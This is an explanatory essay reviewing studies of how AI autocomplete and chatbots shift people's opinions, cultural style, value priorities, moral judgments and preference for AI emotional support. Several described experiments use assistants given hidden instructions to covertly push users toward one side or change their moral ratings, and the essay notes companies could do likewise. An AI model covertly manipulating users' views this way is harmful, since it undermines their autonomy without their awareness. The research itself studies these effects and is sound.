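Autocomplete offers people words to use as their own, unlike a ranked feed, which chooses among other people's posts. In three large experiments, people wrote about a public issue with suggestions that favoured one side, and their opinions moved towards that side. Most of them thought the suggestions were balanced, and warning them about the bias didn't reduce the shift.

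### What a writer sees and does

Many email programs, word processors and web browsers now offer inline autocomplete. When the writer pauses, the software sends the text so far to a language model, which predicts how it might continue. The prediction appears in grey after the cursor, and the writer can press Tab to accept it or keep typing to dismiss it. Older tools offered the next word or two, but a language model can supply whole sentences.

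Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example of someone writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal. After the words "In my view", the software suggests that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The writer may have been about to say that, or the opposite, or may not have decided. They can reject the suggestion with one keystroke, but they have probably read it by then.

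Autocomplete is a nudge, like ranking, but it appears where the writer is looking, while they are working out what to say.

### The 2023 experiment

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) first showed that suggestions favouring one side could change what people think about a public issue as well as what they write. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had hidden instructions to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad. A suggestion began to appear about a second and a half after the writer paused, letter by letter, as if somebody were typing it.

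People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Some people probably accepted suggestions to save effort, since the effect was largest among those who finished fastest. But people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, and the effect was also clear among those who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

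After the task, people gave their own opinions in a survey. In the control group, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the positive assistant. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the positive assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Either shift would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 58th percentile.

The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task, because stating an opinion can commit people to it. Random assignment largely makes up for the lack of earlier answers. At the end, the researchers asked participants what they had thought beforehand, and even these answers differed slightly depending on which assistant they had used. If people misremember their earlier opinions in this way, they will underestimate how much they have changed.

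### Two larger experiments in 2026

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University led the team, which overlapped with that of the earlier study. The paper covers more topics than the earlier study, and one of its experiments compares people's opinions before and after the writing task.

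In one experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, while others got autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about several issues, so that the one about testing wouldn't stand out.

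On a five-point scale, people who had used autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who had written unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions, and weeks later each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, this time from GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The opinions of people who saw them moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one topic, or on people who already agreed with the assistant.

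Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 and 2026 studies, told Science News that just 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. But the team measured survey answers that people gave just after writing an essay. Someone whose answer moved half a point may have moved back by polling day, or may never have been close to changing their vote.

### Why writers don't notice, and why warnings fail

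In the 2023 experiment, 10% of people whose assistant agreed with them noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those whose assistant disagreed with them, 30% noticed, but more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. In the 2026 experiments, about three-quarters of those who got suggestions said the same. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them.

A one-sided case for something a person already believes can easily sound like common sense. People whose assistant suggested text against their own view had a better chance of spotting the bias, because they had counterarguments in mind.

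Writers also feel in control. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, and replayed each session so that participants could explain what they had been thinking. One admitted to having moved away from a neutral position but was comfortable with that, because they could always have taken it back. Participants could reject or edit any suggestion, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant showed them.

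In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in people's opinions. This surprised the researchers, since similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

One possible reason is that people can't learn from a warning what they would have written by themselves. To correct for the bias, they would need to know how much it had influenced them, and most believed it hadn't at all. People who get an explanation afterwards have also just spent several minutes putting a case together. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need help at the moment they see a biased suggestion.

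### What changes the writer's mind

The simplest explanation, that people find the arguments in the suggestions convincing, seems to be only part of the answer. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". But a list of the same arguments had less effect than autocomplete, which wouldn't be expected if the arguments alone were responsible. The comparison isn't perfect, because people saw the list once, before they started, while the suggestions kept appearing when they were short of something to say. Some of the difference may therefore come from attention or repetition.

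In the 2023 experiment, posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence and leaned about as much throughout. If the assistant's arguments had won people over gradually, later sentences might be expected to lean further. But these results only cover what people wrote, and their opinions may have changed differently.

A second explanation is that people are influenced by their own words. Older psychology experiments found that changing what people write can change what they think. Williams-Ceci mentions three theories of why this happens:

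- According to self-perception theory, people who are unsure of their opinion infer it from what they have just written, much as an onlooker would.
- According to cognitive dissonance theory, people adjust their stated opinion so that it matches what they have written.
- According to the biased scanning account, writing for one side brings that side's points to mind, and they are still there when the survey asks for an opinion.

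All three theories fit the finding that autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list, and the team says its experiments weren't designed to distinguish between them. The results for people who accepted no suggestions are harder to explain, at least with the first two theories. About 30% of those with autocomplete in the standardised testing experiment accepted nothing, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. If so, people were not just drawing conclusions from sentences they had borrowed. But Williams-Ceci's wording, that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, might only describe an average across everyone. People who refuse every suggestion are also unusual, so comparing them with the whole control group is not a fair test.

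The third explanation is about timing. Writers normally search their memory for ideas, then look for words to express them. Bhat and colleagues found that suggestions often arrived before this search had finished. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one person said. "I'm reading the sentence." Writers asked whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought themselves. This takes less effort, and a suggestion can pass the test fairly easily. They then often reworded what they had accepted or added examples from their own lives, but kept its main idea.

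Suggestions sometimes influenced even the writers who rejected them. Some people wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined their topic. One, a trained writer, typed faster to stop suggestions from appearing. Two others read the first few suggestions carefully, but within a few minutes they were pressing Tab before reaching the end of the sentence, which looks like the beginning of habituation.

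Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took an average of about 31% of their text from it, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one. Sessions with an assistant lasted about four minutes, with suggestions on screen for almost two. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the positive one wrote more about connecting with others around the world.

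People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, or 1.65 times the odds when the researchers counted only words people had typed themselves. These figures probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because autocomplete continues the text it is given, so someone who has started writing about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. Comparing the two assistants' groups gives better evidence, because people were assigned to them at random. This analysis uses the same data that first showed the shift in opinions, so it helps explain that result but doesn't confirm it independently.

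I think timing probably explains a good deal, because it would help explain both the weaker effect of the list and any shift among people who accepted nothing. It is also compatible with the other explanations, since a suggestion could set the topic, the writer could develop it in their own words, and those words could then affect the writer's opinion. Researchers could test this by withholding suggestions until people had written down their own view. If timing matters most, the shift should become much smaller, but if the arguments matter most, it should mostly remain. Naaman told Science News that he already writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the idea started with him. Bhat and colleagues propose showing suggestions inline only when the writer's direction is clear, and moving those that might change it to a sidebar.

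### Telling writers that an AI has values

Another approach is to describe the AI to people before they start writing. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues had 149 people in India and the United States write two short pieces with autocomplete from GPT-4o, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave. Some of them first saw bar charts of the AI's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. One chart showed how the AI had rated the importance of family, work and religion.

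People who saw the charts relied on the AI about 20% less on average, measured by the share of their final text that came from its suggestions. But only one of the three versions of the treatment differed significantly from the control group. In that version, people saw the charts without first answering the same questions about themselves. The AI supplied 24% of their text, compared with 36% in the control group, and their essays were less alike. Showing people their own values next to the AI's did not help further, although the researchers had expected it to.

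The order of the questions may have contributed to the successful version's result. The group given that version answered the values questions after writing, while the control group answered them before. A third group was the closest match to the control group because it answered the questions first and then saw the charts, and its reliance was not significantly lower.

Even if the charts work, it isn't clear that they help people judge suggestions. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the charts, so people may simply have become warier of all suggestions, like the Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's limitations. The study also measured reliance rather than opinions. If suggestions can influence people who accept none of them, accepting fewer may not protect people much.

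### Do ordinary assistants have the same effect?

The results of the opinion experiments may not carry over to ordinary autocomplete, which has no hidden instruction to praise standardised testing. The researchers biased their assistants on purpose, and in the 2023 study a single hidden instruction at the start was not enough. GPT-3 still tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant may therefore mostly continue in whatever direction the writer has chosen. That might make people surer of what they already think, which is not the effect these experiments measured.

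Naaman replied in Scientific American that bias explicitly built into AI interactions is "a very plausible scenario". A company could easily promote a product or a policy with a sentence or two of hidden instructions to an assistant. But this argument is about what someone might do, and it doesn't establish what the assistants people use now are doing.

Ordinary systems do have leanings that nobody asked for. The researchers behind *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) were able to collect 20 gender-biased statements in Spanish from Google's autocomplete, including one that men suppress their feelings. (Whether people's views can shift when an assistant favours no side at all is a separate question.)

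The best evidence on an assistant that nobody had steered concerns culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English, some with suggestions from GPT-4o and some without. The instructions to the model didn't mention any culture. Its most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the question about a favourite food, and Christmas for the one about a favourite festival.

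Indian participants who got suggestions wrote more like Americans than Indian participants who didn't. The change affected style as well as content, and some described their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. Indian participants also took more of their text from the assistant than Americans did (53% compared with 42%). They edited its suggestions in slightly more of their essays, a sign that the suggestions fitted them less well.

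The timing of a suggestion also seems to matter. In the researchers' tests, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text before the cursor mentioned something Indian. A writer who pauses after "My favourite festival is" may be offered Christmas, but will get help with Diwali after typing its name.

The influence can also run from East to West. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails each to an imaginary boss in their own language. They wrote one email unaided and could start the other two from AI drafts, one direct and one deferential. The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and other signs of an indirect style per 100 words.

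| Writers | Change with the direct draft | Change with the deferential draft | Share of the final email taken from the draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 3.7 fewer markers | 0.2 more | 87% (direct), 90% (deferential) |
| American | 0.5 fewer markers | 4.9 more | 95% (direct), 94% (deferential) |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. The last column suggests a simpler explanation. If people keep about nine-tenths of a draft, their email will sound like the draft, and the change will be largest for those whose usual style is furthest from it. The researchers also chose drafts that contrasted strongly and excluded people who didn't ask for both, including more than a third of the Americans. One of these Americans said that writing the email themselves felt "more genuine".

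The drafts that Japanese users get in everyday use may be less foreign to them than the direct ones in the experiment. When the team prompted three current models in Japanese, all three produced more indirect drafts than in English. AI drafts therefore don't inevitably pull people towards American style, at least when people write in a language that the model handles well.

Neither of these studies shows that people's preferences changed. Someone who accepts "pizza" as their favourite food to finish a paid task may still prefer biryani. Agarwal and colleagues gave participants a short version of Schwartz's value survey after the writing, to confirm that the Indians and Americans differed. Comparing the answers of people who wrote with suggestions to those of people who wrote without them might reveal a change in values, though a few short essays are unlikely to produce one.

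Expectations could change sooner. Sakai and colleagues suggest that people who receive AI-assisted emails may gradually change their idea of how an email should sound. If Japanese managers got used to messages without apologies, employees who still apologised might begin to seem old-fashioned, even if they had never used an assistant. This is conjecture, but the norm around jaywalking changed in a similar way for everyone, including people who never drove.

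### How long the shift lasts

All three opinion experiments surveyed people soon after they wrote. The second 2026 experiment also recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand, which established their starting views but not whether any change lasted. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their study was probably temporary and no larger than the shifts advertising ordinarily produces. According to Dolan, it is also unclear whether repeated use over a long period would increase the effect.

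Single-session experiments could understate or overstate the effect of everyday use. People use autocomplete every day, so a small, consistent push might add up. But they also talk to friends, read the news and meet people who disagree with them, and ordinary assistants don't favour one side so consistently. The shift in the 2023 study was larger, in standard deviations, than the one on X, but that doesn't show that autocomplete influences opinions more. The X experiment covered a range of issues over several weeks, while the 2023 study asked about the subject people had just been writing about.

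On X, the effects of ranking may last because users keep the accounts they have followed. Autocomplete may also have lasting effects, because users put their names to what they write with it. People soon forget an essay they wrote for an experiment, but someone who has posted an argument in public may have to defend it, and may come to believe it more firmly as a result. Researchers could test this by having some people publish what they wrote and asking everyone for their opinions again a month later. A lasting change in attitude would not necessarily mean that people's values had changed.

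## Talking a dilemma through with a chatbot told not to advise

In the autocomplete experiments, researchers deliberately biased the assistants and measured opinions on single issues. But people also ask chatbots to help them think through decisions where two things they care about conflict, such as a better job in another city and a partner who wants to stay. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether such a conversation changes people's value priorities when the chatbot is told not to recommend anything. The conversation changed them moderately, but the difference had disappeared by the next task.

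### How psychologists measure values

Schwartz arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The current version of his theory has 19 values in four groups. The table follows the grouping in *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, which used a Polish version of Schwartz's questionnaire.

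| Group | What it includes | Opposite group | Focus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness to change | Independent thought and action, stimulation, pleasure | Conservation | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, protecting one's public image | Self-transcendence | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition, humility | Openness to change | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Care for people close by, concern for everyone and for nature | Self-enhancement | Social |

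The questionnaire has 57 short portraits of a person, three for each value. People rate each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). In a shorter version used for *Beyond stone and timber*, a study of how people see historic buildings, the portrait for achievement begins, "Being very successful is important to them."

Raw scores can mislead because some people give high ratings to everything. Suppose one person rates achievement 5 and almost everything else 6, while another rates achievement 4 and almost everything else 3. The first person has the higher score for achievement, but it is one of their lowest priorities and one of the second person's highest. Researchers therefore usually subtract each person's average rating from their scores, which puts achievement at about −1 for the first person and +1 for the second.

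Relative priority also matters more for predicting what people do. Most decisions involve more than one value, and according to Schwartz, the trade-off between them guides action. We can't predict whether someone will take a job just from knowing that they care about both their career and their partner.

### The experiment

Rahman and colleagues recruited 200 US adults and randomly assigned 50 each to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and a control group. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the poster, and then rated 19 of the portraits, one for each value. Nobody saw the same dilemma or portrait twice.

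Each of the three dilemmas set personal aims against obligations to others. One was about a better-paid job in another city. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who cared for a disabled sibling and paid half the household's rent had signed a lease two hours away. The researchers varied the order of the dilemmas.

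Only the second round involved AI. People in the three chatbot groups began by asking what was worth weighing in the dilemma, then kept talking until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The chatbot's instructions, which named no values, described it as a "thinking partner" and told it not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The control group read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers had compiled from the output of the same three models. It restated the considerations already in the dilemma, and people couldn't reply to it.

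The main measure was a person's average rating of seven personal portraits minus their average rating of ten social ones. The researchers left out the portraits for public image and humility, which fall on the border between the groups. Rating everything higher raises both averages equally, so it doesn't change the score.

| Chatbot | Shift towards personal focus, relative to the control group | The same shift in standard deviations (d) |
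| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

Someone who rated three of the seven personal portraits one step higher and left the other ratings unchanged would shift by 0.43 points. A shift of 0.31 points would take slightly more than two such increases. Given the spread of people's scores at the start, these shifts would move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentile. All four groups began with a slight social focus, and the three chatbot groups ended the second round with a slight personal focus.

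Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Each round had only three portraits for this group of values, one for achievement and two for power, so the main result depends heavily on a few answers per person. Raw ratings for self-transcendence barely changed. The adjusted scores fell mostly because they subtract each person's average rating, which had risen. People reported giving more weight to success and power without caring much less about others.

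In the third round, everyone wrote about a new dilemma without AI. The chatbot groups' scores were between 0.06 points below and 0.08 points above what the control group's change would predict, and no difference was statistically significant. This round took people only about six minutes, so the effect faded quickly. But about a third of the gap closed because the control group had moved further towards personal focus, and the study was too small to rule out a modest remaining effect.

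One difference did appear in the third round, when people in the chatbot groups had become more alike than those in the control group in how sharply they ranked some values above others, though not in which values they put first. This is hard to interpret because the researchers found no such clear difference straight after the conversations.

### What the control group rules out

Without a control group, the second round would be hard to interpret. Reading about a conflict, writing advice, answering questions about values and reading text from an AI can all change people's answers, and the control group did all four. It also moved towards personal focus, but by much less, so the conversation must have added to the shift.

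The result may come from the extra time and thought people gave the dilemma rather than from anything the chatbot wrote. People in the chatbot groups spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second round, compared with 9 for the control group, and had to put their thoughts into words several times. Perhaps anyone who thinks harder about a stranger's career or wish to leave home also thinks more about ambition. The live chatbots could also raise new points, unlike the fixed text. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group that spent the same time writing out their thoughts alone, and ideally another that talked to a person.

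All three chatbots moved people in almost the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models share a leaning, since earlier audits found that their output tends to reflect the values of rich Western countries, where people put more weight on autonomy and achievement. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that in each dilemma, somebody wants something for themselves and other people stand in the way. A chatbot that keeps asking what the person really wants will draw attention to personal aims, however it was trained. Counting the considerations that each chatbot raised would help to decide between these explanations.

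People's advice picked up some of the chatbot's words. It shared more of its vocabulary with the chatbot's messages in their own conversation than with those in someone else's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma, by five to seven percentage points. People's advice did not become more alike overall, because each person drew on a different conversation. People who borrowed more from the chatbot did not show a larger shift in values. People's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict the shift either, so a user who finds a chatbot fair and helpful can't conclude that it hasn't changed their priorities.

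### Chats designed to change moral judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer-lasting effects from chatbots that were trying to persuade. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After rating each scenario, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scenario again.

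For four of the scenarios, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the participant's rating. If the participant had given more than 5, it brought up mitigating factors such as pressure on the wrongdoer. If they had given less than 5, it brought up harms and neglected duties. For a rating of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four scenarios, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven people rated all the scenarios again about two weeks later.

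| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to move that way anyway. Because of regression to the mean, someone who gives an unusually high rating one day will probably give a lower one next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The average for the unrelated chats doesn't show this, because high ratings falling and low ratings rising cancel out.

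Teng and colleagues checked whether ratings would have changed without persuasion by splitting the unrelated-chat scenarios into those people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below it. Right after the chats, the ratings the chatbot had targeted had moved significantly more than these. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the unrelated-chat condition fell too, while the targeted ones stayed about where they were. The paper reports no test comparing the two over the whole period. The evidence therefore supports an immediate effect of persuasion well, but some of the change that remained after two weeks might have happened without it.

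The title also overstates what changed. Participants judged eight particular acts, and those judgments are attitudes rather than values. A person can become more lenient about one manager's favouritism without caring less about fairness. Even their views on how much the wrongdoers deserved punishment changed little and inconsistently. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, on the grounds that they rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Those ratings are only indirect evidence of what participants noticed.

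The two studies don't establish that persuasion has a lasting effect and neutral conversation doesn't. The neutral chats in Hong Kong were not about the moral scenarios, so their lack of effect doesn't show what a balanced discussion of the same scenario would do. The follow-ups also differed. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again, and people may have remembered the chatbot's arguments or their own last answers. Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities just after people had turned to a new dilemma. Someone might return to their usual priorities within minutes and still hold the opinion they formed about the first dilemma while talking to the chatbot. Asking participants about that dilemma again two weeks later would have tested this.

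### How often users hand over value judgments

Some people want the verdict that the thinking partner withheld. Sharma and colleagues' criterion for disempowerment includes making value judgments that are not authentically one's own, and they also measured how often users of Claude delegated value judgments to it. One Claude model filtered out conversations where delegation was very unlikely, such as requests for help with code, which left about 110,000 of the 1.5 million. A more capable model then rated each remaining conversation on a four-level scale. The table gives examples adapted from the rating model's instructions, with frequencies from Anthropic's summary of the study.

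| Level | Example | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | A user asks about leaving a partner who doesn't share their hobbies, and the chatbot asks what matters to them in the relationship | Almost all conversations |
| Mild | A user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone they had dated, and the chatbot says it was | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Over eight messages about a conflict over a sister's wedding, a user keeps asking whether they were wrong or selfish | 1 in 210 |
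| Severe | A user asks for moral verdicts on their divorce, parenting, career and politics, and says they trust the chatbot's judgment more than their own | 1 in 2,100 |

If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues' illustrative figure, about 48,000 would be severe. In the moderate and severe cases, the chatbot most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a user's partner toxic or manipulative. Users usually asked for these judgments and seldom disputed them.

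The frequencies are approximate. Across all seven of the study's scales, the model's ratings of 50 conversations matched human ratings exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. One level is a large error here because mild cases are three times as common as moderate ones. The filter also missed about 12% of the conversations that the full method would have rated moderate or severe on beliefs, values or actions.

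Even perfect ratings would measure only how much people delegated. A user who asks "Was I wrong?" may want a second opinion and may then ignore it, as people do with friends. The researchers detected no value judgments that were actually distorted, but they had no confirmed example to test their method on. And because they examined each conversation separately, they couldn't tell whether people asked for verdicts more often over time or came to judge others differently.

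The rating scale has another limitation. A chatbot that offers several perspectives, asks what matters to the user and leaves the decision to them is rated "none". The thinking partners in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had very similar instructions, and people's priorities shifted after talking to them. A count of delegated judgments could therefore miss this kind of influence entirely.

### Whether a brief shift matters

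Adaptation has to last, so a change that fades within minutes doesn't count. It could still matter if it comes just before a decision. People consult a chatbot about a job offer because they are about to answer it. If the conversation makes them give success more weight for fifteen minutes, and they accept a job in another city during that time, they will still have to move even if their priorities return to normal.

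Rahman and colleagues make this argument, and cite research showing that the values active during a judgment best predict what a person chooses. But their study doesn't show that anyone chose differently. They had 200 pieces of advice from the second round but never scored whether it favoured personal or social aims. The participants were also advising strangers. With their own job or family at stake, they might have had firmer priorities, or they might have talked for longer and been influenced more. A shift of this size would probably change the decision only for people who were close to undecided, but those may be the people most likely to ask a chatbot for help.

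The shift wouldn't necessarily make decisions worse. The 23-year-old carer might have been giving too little weight to his own life, and a good friend might have told him so. The priorities a person has before a conversation aren't automatically more authentic than the ones they have afterward. The main worry is that the person doesn't know their priorities have changed and so can't consider whether they agree with the change. If the shift fades as quickly as it did in the experiment, someone who sleeps on a decision will make it with priorities closer to their usual ones. This gives some support to Lopez-Lopez and colleagues' untested rule about delaying serious decisions.

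Many brief shifts might also add up to a lasting one. Rahman and colleagues didn't test this, and leave it to future studies whether such shifts recur, weaken with familiarity or accumulate. Some arithmetic suggests that they wouldn't accumulate much by themselves. If each conversation moves a person by 0.4 points, and a tenth of any shift is left when the next conversation starts, the remainder never exceeds 0.05 points, however many conversations the person has. If half were left each time, the remainder would level off at 0.4 points, as large as the original shift. The results from the third round look more like the first case, though this calculation assumes that every conversation pushes in the same direction and that repetition doesn't make the effects last longer.

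Some evidence suggests that reported values can change for longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had detectable effects four weeks later. Unlike the thinking partners, however, that exercise was meant to strengthen a particular value.

Decisions are a more likely route to lasting change. A person who takes the job in the other city will have colleagues who admire ambition, less time with their partner and a reason to believe they chose well. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who act on judgments that aren't their own can end up in circumstances that reflect those judgments, and may not notice. On this account, the conversation's direct effect could disappear the same afternoon, but the new surroundings would still change what the person wants over several years. Researchers could test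 this by comparing people who used a chatbot for a major decision with people who faced a similar decision without one.

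## Getting used to AI for emotional support

Some people tell chatbots about their problems for comfort rather than help with a decision. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that 33% of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether such conversations change whom people want to talk to next. A month of daily chats with ChatGPT moved people's preferences towards AI, unless the chats were about impersonal topics. Even five minutes of conversation changed some people's preferences, although talking to a human stranger seems to have changed more people's preferences than talking to AI.

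### Choosing a human or an AI

The first three studies had 1,951 participants. Each participant recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month, rated how well a human and an AI would respond to it, and chose which they would rather tell. The human was another participant, and therefore a stranger. Study 1, a survey of 250 people, included only these steps. In Studies 2 and 3, with about 850 people each, participants then had a five-minute text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, regardless of their choice. If no human was free within three minutes, the software substituted the AI. The AI was GPT-4o in Study 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Study 3. Human listeners got the same instructions as the AI, and everyone knew which kind of partner they had.

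Most people chose the AI over a stranger, from 63% in Study 3 to 76% in Study 1. Those who chose the AI expected it to be much less judgmental than a stranger and almost as supportive. Those who chose the stranger expected them to be no more judgmental than the AI and far more supportive. Nobody could choose a friend, so these figures don't show that most people would rather confide in AI than in someone they know.

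People who chose the AI and got it were the most satisfied with their conversation, scoring 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who chose the AI but got a human. People who wanted a human but got the AI did not rate its empathy significantly above that of the human listeners. They were still slightly more satisfied than people who talked to a human, so the paper's title is a little too strong. The results also don't show that choosing AI makes its support better, because the people who chose it probably already liked talking to AI. An automated check found the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen the AI, so the difference was in how people received them.

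Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared whether people had first chosen the AI or a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that interacting with AI increased people's willingness to choose it again. But comparing these figures with people's first choices, which they also report, suggests a different emphasis.

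| Partner | Chose AI beforehand | Would choose AI next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap came from people who had talked to a stranger and then moved away from AI. The wording of the two questions differed slightly, and no group went without a conversation, so the comparison is rough. There is a plausible reason for the pattern, though. People who talked to a stranger found them 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected, and fear of judgment was a major reason for choosing the AI in the first place. (The strangers were not especially comforting. People who had chosen a human and got one received less support than they had hoped for.)

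### A month of daily conversations

Study 4 was a trial with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. There was no group without AI. At the start and end, participants said who they would want to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both a chatbot and a human.

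| Conversations | Ticked AI, before and after | Ticked a human, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjustment for people's first answers, the odds of ticking AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. Only the personal group had a significantly larger fall in the share ticking a human than the non-personal group.

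According to the paper's abstract, preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. This is less clear from the open-ended group, whose preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal group's. An automated classifier labelled only 9.6% of the open-ended group's conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% of the personal group's. A few personal conversations may be enough to shift preferences, or people may come to like a chatbot when they can use it as they please, whatever they discuss. Familiarity alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day and its preference hardly changed.

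The personal and non-personal groups also differed by 11 points in their initial preference for AI, more than random assignment would usually produce with about 330 people in each. The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, those who kept to the schedule and completed the surveys, so different kinds of people may have remained in each group. Even after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, far more people selected a human than selected AI.

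### How one evening can decide the next

Shi and colleagues describe choices about emotional support as path-dependent, like choices about whom to follow on X. In an invented example of how this could work, two people each expect a talk with a friend to rate 6 out of 10 for helpfulness and a talk with a chatbot to rate 5. They always pick the option with the higher score, and every good conversation adds two points to that option's score.

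On Monday both people have a bad day. The first calls her friend, whose score rises to 8. The second person's friend is asleep, so he uses a chatbot instead, and its score rises to 7. On Thursday both have another bad day, and this time both friends are awake. The first person calls her friend again. The second uses the chatbot again because its score of 7 is higher than his friend's 6, and its score rises to 9. The two people started with the same preferences but formed different habits because one friend was asleep on Monday.

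The second person has learned something true about the chatbot. But calling his friend on Thursday might have helped just as much, and he won't find out while he keeps opening the chatbot instead.

The studies show that a conversation can affect the next stated choice, and that a month of conversations can affect stated preferences. They don't show that people then act on the new preference and that this strengthens it, because Shi and colleagues didn't track whom people actually turned to. The effect of a single conversation may also wear off. In Kirk and colleagues' research, people who talked once to a deliberately friendly AI were no keener on AI company a month later than people who had talked once to a colder one.

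### Learning about AI or expecting more of people

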